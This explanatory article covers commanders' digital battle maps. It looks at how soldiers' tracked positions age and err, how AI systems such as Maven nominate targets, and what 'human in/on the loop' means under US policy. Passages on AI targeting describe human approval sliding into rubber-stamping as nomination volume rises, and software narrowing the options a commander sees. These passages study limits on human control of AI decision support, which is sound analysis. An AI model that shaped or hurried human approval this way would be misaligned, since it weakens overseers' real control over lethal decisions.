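# Tracking every soldier and supervising AI-assisted targeting from a commander's screen: safety, error and accountability

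## What does a commander's screen show, and what does "human on the loop" mean?

A modern headquarters runs much of a battle from a digital map that shows the positions of enemy forces and its own troops, sometimes down to the single soldier. In some armies, software also detects or proposes targets and puts them on the same map. The display then combines two different technologies, one for tracking people who want headquarters to know where they are and one for detecting people who mostly don't. An officer using such a display often supervises a process that is already running, and approves, changes or stops its output instead of working through each attack from the start.

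The US military relied on one such display, the Maven Smart System, in its 2026 war with Iran. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the programme, called it "Google Earth for war" in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026). She described white dots on a map, each with its elevation, its coordinates, what is there and whether it is friend or foe. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called it "essentially an overlay" in Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), because it layers sensor data, satellite images, intelligence on enemy troops and information on deployments.

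Friendly and enemy dots on a commander's screen come from different kinds of evidence, though they may look alike. A friendly dot appears because a radio or handheld device sent its own position to headquarters. This automatic reporting and display of one's own troops and vehicles is called friendly-force tracking, or blue force tracking in US usage. The enemy doesn't send such reports, so a sensor has to detect something, and software or an analyst then infers what it is. The result is a track, the system's running estimate of where one object is, where it is heading and what it is. If a drone camera is following a truck and the truck drives under trees, the track may end there, or the system may attach it to the next truck that comes out.

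Most civilians have no dot on the map. Staff who follow the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* first classify a track as friendly, foe or neutral, then identify the type of vehicle or aircraft and, when possible, its intent. A civilian can appear as a neutral symbol only after someone detects and identifies them, because forces don't give civilians transmitters. An empty area of the map can mean that no one is there or that no sensor looked. The targeting process accounts for civilians separately, through a list of things that forces may not strike and estimates of the harm that a planned attack would do to bystanders.

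The shared map is officially called the common operational picture. The Pentagon defined it as "a single identical display of relevant information shared by more than one command", according to Nextgov's *Defense COPs out to UDOP* (2003). The article reports that officials already wanted a looser, user-defined picture, into which each user would pull the information he or she needed. Sõnaveeb's *COP*, an entry in an Estonian database of military terms, still gives both meanings, the identical display and a picture built on common data but tailored to the user. Two officers who drew on the same data may therefore have seen different things, which matters when an investigator later asks what a commander knew.

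Software that sorts this information or recommends actions, including targets, is a decision-support system as long as it does not itself release a weapon. A target nomination is a proposal, made by software or a person, to consider a particular object or person for attack. A nomination is not an order, and US procedure requires a good deal more before it can become one.

### From detection to strike

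US doctrine divides an attack into six steps, which officers informally call the kill chain. The table follows the Department of Defense's joint targeting doctrine (2018), the last public edition.

| Step | What happens | What has to come out of it |
|---|---|---|
| Find | A sensor or a patrol detects something that might be a target | A potential target, nominated for closer study |
| Fix | Sensors turn towards it; analysts confirm what it is and where | Positive identification, a location precise enough for a weapon, an estimate of how long the opportunity will last |
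| Track | Sensors follow it | An unbroken track; if contact breaks, staff probably repeat the fix step and perhaps the find step |
| Target | Staff check it against the commander's guidance, the law of war, the rules of engagement and the no-strike list, estimate collateral damage and match a weapon to it | A decision to engage and a chosen way of doing so |
| Engage | The order goes to a crew or unit, which has to receive and understand it, and attacks | The attack |
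| Assess | Staff make a first check of whether the weapon hit and what damage it did | A report, sometimes with a recommendation to strike again |

If staff decide during the find step that a detection is not a target, they discard it or enter it on the no-strike list. If they cannot tell, under the doctrine, they keep looking.

The time available for continued observation varies enormously. Planners usually work three to four days ahead on targets they already know, but for a target that turns up during the fighting, the same six steps may have to fit into minutes. The U.S. Air Force warns that the target step can be the longest because it has so many requirements, which include most of the checks that protect civilians. A faster find step sends more nominations per hour to the people who do these checks, so each nomination gets less attention unless more people are added. Speeding up the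 find step therefore does not by itself make strikes faster or better.

AI has most visibly sped up the find and fix steps. Maven takes in more than 179 data feeds, Manson said in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), and helps to detect and locate targets before anyone authorises a strike. Some drones can also recognise and follow a target on their own, as Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* explained in July 2026. Software also helps with the target step. Newsmax described a demonstration in which a Pentagon official showed Maven turning an observed threat into a targeting workflow, weighing the available forces and presenting a commander with options. Just Security adds that AI in the Iran war automated or advised on work both before and after firing, though there is little public detail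 about the work after firing. On the engage step, an official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets", in a report NDTV published as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for the human's role come from control engineering, where a loop runs from a sensor to a controller to a machine and back. Major Jason DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, found a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA that divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. By 2012, campaigners against "killer robots" were sorting weapons into three categories, and DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, still uses their definitions. With a human in the loop, the system cannot carry out an action, such as a strike, until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the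 system can act by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene or stop it. With the human out of the loop, the system selects and attacks targets with no human input.

A practical way to tell the first two apart is by what happens if the person does nothing. The strike goes ahead with a human on the loop, but not with a human in the loop.

American policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, sorts them in other words. Its current text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), and the glossary contains three categories:

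- A semi-autonomous weapon system is one intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.
- An autonomous weapon system, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous one whose design lets operators step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

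The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) pairs these with in, out of and on the loop respectively. The pairing is handy but tidier than the directive, in which operator-supervised weapons are a subset of autonomous weapons. A reader who takes "on the loop" for a slightly relaxed form of "in the loop" has therefore misplaced the boundary. Under US policy, a weapon with a human on the loop has already crossed into autonomy. (A smaller change turns out to be harmless. Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the revision dropped the word "human" before "operator", but the glossary still defines an operator as a person.)

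Software in a semi-autonomous weapon may acquire, track and identify potential targets, cue them to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected and time the shot, as long as the operator decides which targets to select. A "specific target group" has to be something like a particular formation of enemy tanks, not all tanks of a certain model wherever they are. Just Security describes a case in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against one formation, but the tanks have scattered to hide by the time the drones arrive. The directive doesn't make clear whether a human has still selected those targets if the swarm then hunts them one by one.

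The same drone can have a human in the loop or on the loop, depending on its settings and on the orders of the unit that flies it. Anduril, an American defence company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an "operator on the loop" because the aircraft can carry out a whole mission cycle by itself. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on whether to engage, which puts the human in the loop.

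The commander's screen fits none of the three categories well. The directive applies to weapon systems and expressly excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons. A program that nominates targets but releases no weapons would seem to fall outside it, and DiNapoli describes a regulatory gap for AI in target development. So a military can comply with a careful definition of who selects a missile's target even when a program outside that definition has done most of the selecting.

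### When approval turns into monitoring

Manson describes an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of Maven at first but came round to it. He was soon clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared on his screen, with little view of why the machine had flagged them. He was formally in the loop because each nomination waited for his click, but in practice he was close to being on the loop. He accepted nominations by default, and would stop a wrong one only if he noticed a problem in time.

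This is a secondhand account of one man's experience, so it shows that the slide can happen but not how common it is. His clicks accepted potential targets and did not fire anything. But the commander who later approves a strike relies on a list built from such clicks, and may assume a person has already checked each entry.

The volume of targets makes the slide easy to understand. According to GZERO Media, Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models to it, and 5,000 afterwards. One person checking 5,000 nominations a day without a break would have about 17 seconds for each. A hundred people on twelve-hour shifts would have about 14 minutes, so staffing matters as much as the speed of the software. Far fewer targets were actually struck. Newsmax, citing the Center for Strategic and International Studies, put the American campaign in Iran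 at 300 to 500 targets a day after its first three weeks. Even so, critics raised concerns about the pace at a September 2026 hearing in Washington, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

Speed limits a commander's oversight, and so does the software's selection of options. By the time the commander gives approval, the software has already chosen which object deserves attention and which responses to offer, so the approval covers only the choice that remains. A commander given three ways to strike a building can compare them carefully without ever asking whether the building is labelled correctly.

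The two arrangements still differ. If the radio link fails or the targeter falls asleep, a true in-the-loop system stops and an on-the-loop system carries on. The click also records who made the decision. These safeguards help against a runaway machine, but do much less against a plausible mistake that a tired person approves.

In February 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of the command that defends North America, told senators that the military had to move from a human in the loop, and sometimes a human who "is the loop", to a human on the loop, so that decisions could keep pace with events. The targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 also favours this change. Bloomberg's report, as carried by NDTV, quotes the doctrine's vision of "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine describes current "human in the loop" systems as ones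 in which a human initiates the action. The artillery targeter is hard to classify under that description, because the machine started the process and he consented. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", which doesn't specify which decisions count as critical.

### The objection to the metaphor

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, would drop the word "loop" altogether. They argue that "human in the loop" reassures people without describing anything, much as "greenwashing" does for the environment, because "loop" can mean two arrangements. In an information loop, a person is kept up to date but not expected to act, like someone copied into an email. In a control loop, the person receives information and sends back an instruction that changes what the machine does. "An officer is in the loop" could mean either,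 so a reader can't tell what the officer can see, when he can intervene, or whether his intervention changes anything.

The paper goes further and claims that AI decision systems contain no real loop, because outcomes do not routinely flow back to the sources that fed the decision. This seems too strong for targeting, where the assess step does send information back and can trigger a second strike. But the first information to come back is whether the weapon hit and how much damage it did, so a precise hit on a misidentified house can pass that check. The paper's argument is also conceptual, covers AI decisions in general, and does not include a study of military staffs. It therefore cannot show how much control a targeting officer has, though it does show that the label is not evidence of the officer's level of control.

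DiNapoli reaches a similar conclusion from a legal perspective. He points out that the same driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the loop means driving the car, and on the loop if it means keeping a distance from the vehicle ahead. He also objects that the term sets no minimum for the quality of the human's involvement, and that it draws attention away from the people who made important choices during design and testing.

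The terms are still useful despite these objections, but "the system has a human in the loop" is incomplete unless it specifies which decision the human is in the loop for. The same headquarters may have a person in the loop for releasing a weapon, on the loop for ranking targets, and out of the loop when software decides which of a thousand detections never reach the screen. Used this way, the terms describe who can stop what. They do not settle what happens to command when one officer can see every soldier and every proposed target at once, or who is responsible for a death when a person approved the strike but a process he could barely inspect had prepared the choice.

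## How does a soldier's position reach the screen, and how accurate is it?

The symbol for a soldier on a commander's map shows where the soldier's device was when it last sent a report, which may have been two seconds or twenty minutes ago. The device measures its position to within a few metres under an open sky. Most of the error on the screen arises later, because the soldier keeps moving while the report is queued, in transit or lost.

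### From satellite to symbol

A sergeant on foot wears a smartphone on her chest, connected by cable to a radio, as US infantry leaders have done since the early 2010s. A receiver in the phone or the radio picks up signals from navigation satellites, each of which broadcasts the time and its own orbit. The receiver compares the arrival times of at least four signals and solves for four unknowns: latitude, longitude, height and the error of its own cheap clock. The clock error matters because a radio signal travels about 300 metres in a millionth of a second.

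A phone with a clear view of the sky can usually fix its position to within about five metres, with a larger error in height. Under trees, in a steep valley or between tall buildings, obstacles block some signals and reflect others, and the error can grow to tens of metres. Indoors, the receiver may find no position at all. A five-metre error is small enough for finding a platoon, but it can place a soldier on the wrong side of a wall, and the height error can place them on the wrong floor.

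Software then puts the position in a short message with a time and an identifier. The identifier belongs to the device, so if two sergeants pick up each other's equipment, their symbols swap places on every map. Soldiers usually read positions as military grid references. Troops who tried a new convoy-planning app at Fort Carson asked for grid references, and the developers added them within a week, according to Colorado Politics' *Fort Carson soldiers develop app to plan convoys* (2026). A ten-digit grid reference identifies a one-metre square even if the receiver was twenty metres off, so more digits don't mean the position is accurate.

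The radio then has to transmit the soldier's position. Handheld radios have a short range, and Breaking Defense's *Wi-Fi Goes To War* (2013) describes a brigade whose vehicles relayed signals over longer distances. A hill or a crowded channel can stop the message. Many systems don't resend a lost position report, because a newer one will follow anyway. This reduces network traffic but leaves the old position on the map for another reporting cycle. The hardware can also fail. The brigade's commander, Colonel Sam Whitehurst, complained that driving over potholes knocked something loose.

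If headquarters is beyond radio range, the report may go by satellite. Relaying it through a satellite in geosynchronous orbit, nearly 36,000 kilometres up, takes about a quarter of a second, so delays of minutes have other causes, such as a slow reporting schedule, a queue for scarce capacity or a terminal that has lost its connection.

At the receiving end, a server collects the reports, removes duplicates, converts them into a common format and passes them on. Osborn (2026) describes one commercial product that translates between six military and drone message formats. This step can introduce errors that nobody notices. If one format has a field for the uncertainty of a position and the next has none, the uncertainty is lost in translation and the position looks exact. If the software doesn't recognise that two identifiers belong to the same sergeant, the map shows that sergeant twice.

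A map application draws the symbol only after that. The US Army's newest command system, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), divides much the same chain into four layers: transport (radios and satellite links), infrastructure (servers), data (common formats and ways to share them) and applications (including the map). A unit can have some layers without the others, which matters when judging what the Army has fielded.

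### How far a soldier can move between reports

The simplest estimate of how far a symbol may be from its soldier is speed multiplied by the age of the report:

possible displacement = speed × age

A soldier walking at 1.5 metres per second may be 90 metres from a position reported 60 seconds ago. A vehicle driving at 54 kilometres an hour may be 4.5 kilometres from its position reported five minutes ago.

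| Age of the report | Soldier walking at 1.5 m/s | Vehicle at 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 4.5 m | 45 m |
| 10 seconds | 15 m | 150 m |
| 60 seconds | 90 m | 900 m |
| 5 minutes | 450 m | 4.5 km |
| 30 minutes | 2.7 km | 27 km |

These figures are upper limits for someone who keeps to that speed in a straight line. A soldier in a trench may not have moved at all, and one running for cover will exceed the table's figures for a few seconds. The original measurement error adds to these figures, but it soon stops mattering. After a little over three seconds, the walking soldier has moved farther than a five-metre satellite error.

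Because the soldier could have gone in any direction, the area to search grows with the square of the position report's age. A 90-metre radius encloses about 2.5 hectares, or three to four football pitches. A radius of 4.5 kilometres encloses about 64 square kilometres, slightly more than Manhattan. The distance between two symbols is even less certain, because both soldiers may have moved. If two walking soldiers each reported a minute ago, that distance could be wrong by 180 metres.

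A position report keeps ageing after it arrives, until the next one replaces it, so a headquarters that measures only the transmission delay will underestimate how old a symbol on the screen can be. Suppose the sergeant's device reports every 60 seconds and each report takes 20 seconds to arrive. Her symbol is 20 seconds old when it updates and 80 seconds old just before the next update, so while she walks, the possible error ranges from 30 to 120 metres. If one report goes missing, the symbol's age reaches 140 seconds and the possible error reaches 210 metres.

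More frequent reports keep the positions on screen more current, but they add to network traffic. Nearly 9,000 soldiers in six brigades had the chance to try NGC2 in a July 2026 exercise, according to AFCEA, a professional association for military communications. If each had carried a transmitter that reported once a minute, the network would have had to carry about 150 position reports a second. Reporting every ten seconds would have raised that to about 900, not counting relays or the traffic needed to update everyone's map. More frequent transmission also gives an enemy more chances to detect the sender.

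Claims about a command system's speed therefore need some care. Osborn writes that NGC2 has cut the time between detecting a target and attacking it to milliseconds, but elsewhere in the same article the figure is seconds. The Army hopes to cut it from hours to minutes, according to Charter97's *WSJ назвала важнейший гаджет для военных США в эпоху дешевых БПЛА* (2026), a Russian-language summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Whichever figure is right, faster processing can't update a position that the soldier's device sent five minutes ago.

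### How a map shows or hides an old position

The message that places a symbol on the screen often includes the information needed to judge it. Cursor on Target, a message format that the US military has used since the early 2000s, has fields for when the sender's software created the report and when the report expires. Other fields give the horizontal and vertical error in metres, and a code shows how the position was obtained, which distinguishes a satellite fix from a person's estimate. The format also has a standard value for "error unknown", so a message can be complete without indicating how accurate the position is.

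The officer's view depends on how the map application uses these fields. The Team Awareness Kit, a phone-based map that uses this format, turns a contact grey once its report has expired. This is useful, but the colour shows only whether a report has expired, not how old it is. The sender's settings determine the expiry time. If they allow ten minutes, a soldier can walk 900 metres from her displayed position before her symbol turns grey.

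Zooming out can also hide errors. On a screen 2,000 pixels wide that shows 20 kilometres of ground, each pixel covers 10 metres, so a 40-pixel symbol covers 400 metres and hides a 90-metre error. If the officer zooms in until the screen shows one kilometre, the same error is 180 pixels long and the symbol may sit on the wrong building. The map looks sharper, but the position data is no more accurate. Higher headquarters often replace individual symbols with one for the whole unit, placed near the middle of its members, where there may be no soldier.

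A display would show the uncertainty better if it drew a circle around each symbol, starting at the size of the measurement error and growing as the report aged. It could also print the time of the last report or gradually fade the symbol. A few hundred growing circles would soon cover the map, so a designer could reasonably show them only for soldiers near a planned strike, where 90 metres matters most.

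Some software can move a symbol along its last known course between position reports. This works tolerably for a truck on a desert road but badly for infantry in a town. It also replaces an old observation with a guess, so the officer needs some mark to tell the two apart. Without one, a smoothly moving symbol looks more trustworthy than one that jumps every minute, even if the smooth one is wrong.

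### When someone jams the satellites or the network

Satellite navigation and the radio network can fail separately, and the map looks different in each case.

Navigation signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out. The sergeant's radio may still work, but her device has no new position to send. Depending on its software, it may send nothing, repeat the last position or let her mark her position on the map by hand. If it repeats the last position and the server calculates the position's age from when the message arrived, the symbol will look current even though the measurement is old.

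A more capable opponent may send false navigation signals, known as spoofing. The receiver then calculates a position that looks normal but is wrong, and the network delivers it promptly. Fading or growing circles would not warn the officer, because they show only the position's age and ordinary error. The officer may instead notice signs such as a soldier who appears to jump three kilometres in a second, or a whole company that appears to stand on one spot. Military receivers can use encrypted signals that are much harder to imitate, though strong jamming can still block them. Motion sensors can keep updating a position for a while without satellites, but their error grows with time.

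If an enemy jams the radio network instead, the sergeant may know where she is while headquarters doesn't. On headquarters' screen, her symbol stays at its last reported position until it expires. A motionless symbol could mean that she has stopped, that her radio can't reach the network, that her battery is flat or that she is dead. Nearby soldiers may still exchange positions directly, so the squad's map can be more accurate than the division's.

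Armies try to keep several data routes open. NGC2 can use private 5G, satellites and ground radio links, according to *Army leaders*, a release carried by DVIDS, the US military's media service. In the brigade that Breaking Defense visited in 2013, headquarters already had three levels of fallback in case it lost its main antenna. But fallbacks at headquarters do little for a sergeant whose own radio can't reach the nearest vehicle.

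In a May 2026 exercise in Colorado, a division fought through cyber and electromagnetic attacks, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). The announcement doesn't include the share of position reports that got through or how old they were on arrival, which a commander would need to know.

Ordinary conditions such as heat have also caused problems. Charter97 reports that on the Indonesian island of Sumatra, soldiers' phones overheated at about 32 degrees Celsius, connections dropped and location data was sometimes inaccurate, but it does not give the size of the error. DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) reports that connection problems and overheating were so frequent in the Mojave Desert in July 2026 that some troops cooled their antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. Axios' *Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in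 California desert* (2026) also describes soldiers struggling with connectivity and heat. When a soldier's symbol freezes on the screen, headquarters may suspect jamming even though the phone has just overheated.

### From vehicles to individual soldiers

Over about two decades, the US Army moved its tracking devices from vehicles onto soldiers' bodies. The number of people who can see the positions also grew, though more slowly, and they are not always the same people who are being tracked. The table compares the main systems. Ukraine's Delta differs from the others because it mostly maps the enemy.

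| System | Whose position it reports | Who can see it | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Force Tracker and its radio-based sibling | Equipped vehicles and aircraft | Crews with a terminal, and headquarters | Fielded and used in war since 2003, with later upgrades |
| Nett Warrior | Leaders and, in the 2013 version, every soldier with the right radio | Leaders down to a team of four, and their superiors | Fielded to infantry units from 2013 |
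| Team Awareness Kit | Anyone with a linked phone or tracker | Other users on the same network, vehicles and command posts | In everyday use |
| Delta (Ukraine) | Mainly enemy forces, entered by users or fed in from sensors | Authorised users at many levels | In use in the war |
| NGC2 | Units and soldiers with linked devices | In principle, every level from soldier to corps | Tested by two divisions; partly fielded elsewhere |

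In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US and British forces tracked their own vehicles. Each equipped vehicle had a satellite-navigation receiver, a computer with a map, and a network link. Some units used ground radios, which need a fairly clear path between them, and others used satellites, which suited columns spread over hundreds of kilometres. The early satellite version sent a position every few minutes or after the vehicle had covered a set distance, so the five-minute row in the table of displacements is realistic for a moving convoy.

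Crews could see their own vehicle and others fitted with terminals on the map, and headquarters could see them too. Vehicles without a terminal had no symbol. Infantry who got out of a vehicle left their tracker behind, so the map continued to show only where the vehicle was parked.

Land Warrior, which the US Army sent to Iraq in 2007, was the first serious attempt at a map that soldiers could wear. It showed squad and team leaders the positions of the rest of their unit in a small eyepiece on the helmet. In testing, the network took about ten seconds to update everyone's position, and manufacturers promised to cut this to a third, according to StrategyPage's *Infantry* (2011). A soldier walks about 15 metres in ten seconds, and about 5 metres in a third of that time. StrategyPage argued that the display could save lives inside buildings, but satellite positions are least accurate there,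 and an additional error of 15 metres is likely to place a soldier in the wrong room.

Land Warrior's successor, Nett Warrior, started with much the same heavy equipment and then switched to commercial smartphones. In a 2011 exercise, its tracking sometimes showed soldiers who were standing next to each other as kilometres apart. Connections dropped repeatedly, and applications could take minutes to start working. Walking between position updates can't plausibly explain such large errors, so the fault lay in the measurement, the data or the software, and more frequent reporting alone would not have fixed it.

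The version that the 10th Mountain Division was training with in 2013 worked better. Every soldier's radio sent a locator signal, and the network plotted it on superiors' screens. Only leaders, down to the head of a four-man fireteam, were given phones. The Army had decided after testing that phones would distract ordinary riflemen too much, so riflemen were tracked but could not see the positions themselves. One staff sergeant told Breaking Defense that it was key for a leader to "see exactly where everybody is".

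The Team Awareness Kit runs on ordinary Android phones, which made the map cheaper to extend. The US Air Force Research Laboratory developed the software, and soldiers, police and rescue teams use versions of it. Anyone on the same network with the right permissions can appear on the map and see others. In 2024 the US Army ran it on soldiers' phones, in vehicles and on Windows computers at command posts during a large training exercise. Defense One (2024) reported that this was its first use at several levels of command at one of the Army's main combat training centres. Soldiers still used it for maps in January 2026, during trials of the newer system meant to connect everything.

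Ukraine's Delta system grew out of work by volunteers and the defence ministry, and the government cleared it for use across the armed forces in early 2023. It runs on ordinary laptops, tablets and phones, and stores its data in the cloud. Users share what drones, sensors and observers have found. Delta is best known for mapping mostly Russian forces, so it is a poor example of tracking every soldier. When a unit marks its own position by hand, the map can be out of date if no one remembers to update it, even if the network relays updates within ten seconds.

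Headsets have advanced less than the phones. Microsoft built one for the US Army that laid maps and other information over the soldier's view, but it gave some soldiers headaches and nausea in tests. In 2025 Anduril took over the programme, and the Army commissioned new prototypes from Anduril and Rivet. The soldiers on Sumatra wore their maps on their chests, as the 10th Mountain Division had thirteen years earlier. A headset would save soldiers from looking down, but it would lay the same outdated positions over the real street, where a 15-metre error would be easier to notice but perhaps more dangerous if a soldier believed it.

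### What the US Army has fielded and what it has promised

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is meant to use shared data in place of separate systems for artillery, supplies, airspace and other functions. A battalion and its higher headquarters tried an experimental version in March 2025, according to the U.S. Army's *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award*. The 4th Infantry Division then tested all four layers of the system, while the 25th focused at first on the shared data layer. In June 2026 the Army chose Anduril to lead a common version of that layer, with Palantir and Raft as partners.

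The shared data layer changes who can see a soldier's position more than how that position is measured. A position report no longer has to stay inside the application that received it, so an artillery planner and a supply officer can use the same report. Lieutenant Colonel Ruben Rangel of the 4th Infantry Division told Osborn that the layer is accessible from all levels of command, though this doesn't mean that every private sees everything. If a position is missing from the shared layer, it is now missing from everyone's map.

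Troops at the lower levels found the real-time location tracking useful in the Mojave exercise, DefenseScoop reported after talking to dozens of soldiers. A caption in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* describes a small-unit leader there following his unit's advance on an NGC2 device. So the tracking worked at least some of the time for some leaders in an exercise. The Fort Carson app, which soldiers had used to plan more than 200 convoys by June 2026, has only the trucks' planned positions so far. Its developers told Colorado Politics that they would like it to follow a convoy's progress in real time "eventually".

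The 4th Infantry Division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, called NGC2 "ready, but not done" after the exercise, and the Army began sending it to other units. Lawrence (2026) reported in *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* that the corps, based in Texas, was receiving the transport and infrastructure layers in September 2026, but not the data and application layers. Its soldiers were getting new satellite antennas and servers to replace a network dating from 2004. I Corps, which covers the Pacific, is due to get all four layers, starting with software in October.

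Joe Welch, who runs the Army's purchases of command systems, told DefenseScoop that it is easier to provide data and applications to higher headquarters than to get the right radios and small computers to units further down. A corps could therefore have a new map before its soldiers have the equipment to keep it current. General Christopher LaNeve, the acting chief of staff, said that the Army still had to work out a "basis of issue", meaning how many devices each kind of unit gets. Until it does, showing every soldier on the screen will remain a goal for most of the Army.

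The schedule also depends on money. The Army wants to equip all 11 divisions within about five years, at two or three a year (Smith, 2026, *US Army to Roll Out Next-Gen C2 to All Divisions*). Charter97 reports that fielding could end in 2032. I Corps hopes to have the system across its units by the end of September 2027, but its commander, Lieutenant General Matt McFarlane, said in October 2026 that this depended on resources he didn't control. Congress had not yet approved the funds (Ceder, 2026, *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*). For several years, a commander's map may therefore combine positions that some soldiers report every few seconds, some vehicles every few minutes and some allies by voice, perhaps all shown in the same shade of blue.

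## Does seeing every soldier lead to better command or to micromanagement?

A commander who can see a squad on the map can send it help sooner, but can also start giving the orders that its sergeant used to give. Armies have argued since the 1990s about which of these effects matters more. Most of the evidence that networked units fight better comes from exercises and from officers who served in Iraq in 2003, while the evidence of micromanagement is nearly all anecdotal. Since then, officers in the war in Ukraine have spent several years directing small groups of infantry using live drone video.

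### The case for a shared picture

Without tracking, headquarters radios a platoon leader to find out where his platoon is. He stops what he is doing, works out a grid reference and reads it aloud, and a clerk moves a marker on the map. A neighbouring company may call ten minutes later with the same question. Automatic position reports replace most of these calls and leave the radio free for what the map can't show, such as a shortage of ammunition. Two units about to cross paths can also see this themselves, without waiting for headquarters to notice.

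Tracking can also help a wounded soldier if her device still works, because an evacuation crew knows where to go even when nobody beside her can describe the place. But it does little to shorten the journey to a medical post. RUSI's *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, a field study by a British defence think tank, describes units that prefer to collect their wounded at night with ground robots. Once the robot arrives at the pick-up point, it often takes two to three hours to bring the casualty to a medical post.

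Supporters also claim that a shared picture lets junior officers act without orders, because they no longer have to ask what everyone else is doing. *Network Centric Warfare* argues that units spread over a wide area can use a detailed shared picture of the battle to "self-synchronise", meaning that they adjust to one another in line with the commander's intent. For example, if a company sees on the map that its neighbour has stopped at a river, it can slow down to avoid exposing its own flank without waiting for headquarters.

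Supporters pointed to the 2003 invasion of Iraq as proof. A briefing by the Pentagon's Office of Force Transformation quotes Lieutenant General David McKiernan, who commanded the land forces, as saying his side could make and carry out decisions "faster than any opponent". John Garstka, who helped devise the theory, told AFCEA that the network had improved information sharing by a factor of ten to a hundred. He also admitted that the picture of enemy forces was on a different network, which caused some of the commanders' main difficulties.

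Both men had a stake in the result, and the Americans also controlled the air, so the invasion doesn't show how much the network contributed by itself. *Army Network-Enabled Operations* (Bonds, Peters and colleagues, 2012), a more detached study, similarly concluded that networks had let US forces move faster and fight more aggressively. Its survey of officers also found that soldiers and leaders were putting time and resources into informal networks, which suggests that the official ones did not give them everything they needed.

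### Mission command

Mission command means giving subordinates an aim and letting them decide how to achieve it. Singer (2009), in *Tactical Generals*, traces it to nineteenth-century Prussian generals, who distinguished leading by task from leading by orders. The story goes that their commander's only order before the 1864 invasion of Schleswig was that he wanted to sleep in the enemy's capital within the week.

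Modern orders are longer but work on the same principle. A lieutenant told to "hold the bridge until noon so that the supply column can cross" knows what to do if the enemy turns up at a ford instead. "Put your machine gun behind the bakery" may be better advice for the next five minutes, but it wouldn't help the lieutenant respond to that change.

The US Army's manual on command, quoted in Modern War Institute's *Data Defeat*, defines mission command as an approach that "empowers subordinate decision making and decentralized execution appropriate to the situation". The manual's reasoning is that no one person ever knows enough to make every important decision in combat, or could keep up with them all.

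Supporters and critics of the shared map both accept this reasoning. Supporters say that subordinates decide better when they can see what their commander sees, while critics say that a general who can see what a lieutenant sees will start deciding for him. The phrase "appropriate to the situation" fits both views, because a general who takes over can always claim that the situation called for it. The disagreement is therefore about how senior officers behave when they have a detailed screen in front of them. An opinion article in Task & Purpose, an American military news site, claims that Army leaders profess mission command in public but complain in private of rampant micromanagement.

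### Generals who direct squads

Peter W. Singer, a political scientist then at the Brookings Institution, collected the best-known examples in interviews with US officers. While a special forces captain was hunting an insurgent in Iraq, a brigadier general four levels above him watched drone video in Baghdad and told him by radio where to put individual soldiers. During one battle, four generals told a battalion commander where to position his units. In Afghanistan, three senior commanders gave a Marine officer different orders. One told him to seize a town 50 miles away, which he did, another told him to seize only the road outside it, and the third told him only to patrol within five miles of his base.

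Singer also gives the generals' side. Commanders know their own intent best, and subordinates have lost battles by misunderstanding it. One four-star general proudly told Singer that he had watched a compound for two hours, satisfied himself that insurgents were using it, ordered the strike and even chosen the size of the bomb. The general expected to answer for any civilian deaths, so he wanted to check for himself, and the care he took over that one strike is hard to fault.

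A general can't do this often. One who spends two hours on each strike gets through six in a twelve-hour shift. At the pace of the American campaign in Iran, 300 to 500 targets a day, this level of attention would have needed at least 50 generals working such shifts. Singer also asks who was doing the general's job in the meantime. The captain whose decision he took over could not fill in for him.

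Senior officers also tend to overestimate how much the screen shows them. During Operation Anaconda, a battle in Afghanistan in 2002, American commanders watched live video of al-Qaeda fighters crossing a mountain and took them for Americans, because the plan called for Americans to be there. Major Louis Bello, who coordinated fire support in that battle, said the video drew commanders' attention to what they could see, while more important things were often happening elsewhere.

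The tracking map had a similar effect on General Tommy Franks, who commanded the invasion of Iraq. Early in the war, he reportedly saw several American units on the display with no Iraqi units near them, concluded that the Americans were idle and berated his land commander. The units were in one of the hardest fights of the invasion, against bands of irregular fighters too small to be shown on a map of that scale. Franks would have been wrong even if the map had shown every American unit in its correct position.

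Subordinate officers adapt to this attention by holding off until a senior person has looked. Four of the people Singer interviewed called this the "Mother, may I?" syndrome. One Air Force officer said he had information that could have saved lives, but that it "sat in someone's e-mail queue for six hours".

Some may also choose actions that look good on camera. Ryan O'Leary, a former company commander in Ukraine, complained that drone crews concentrate on killing infantry because it looks impressive on video and produces good statistics, while Russian supply lines 10 to 40 kilometres behind the front go largely untouched. In Babel's *Combat commanders argue over why the front is faltering*, Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, blames a lack of resources instead. Both could be right, since a crew with few long-range drones has to attack nearby targets.

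Singer's cases show that such interference happened in combat and at several levels of command, but they don't show how often. Many of his sources are anonymous, and officers are more likely to remember a general who called than one who only watched.

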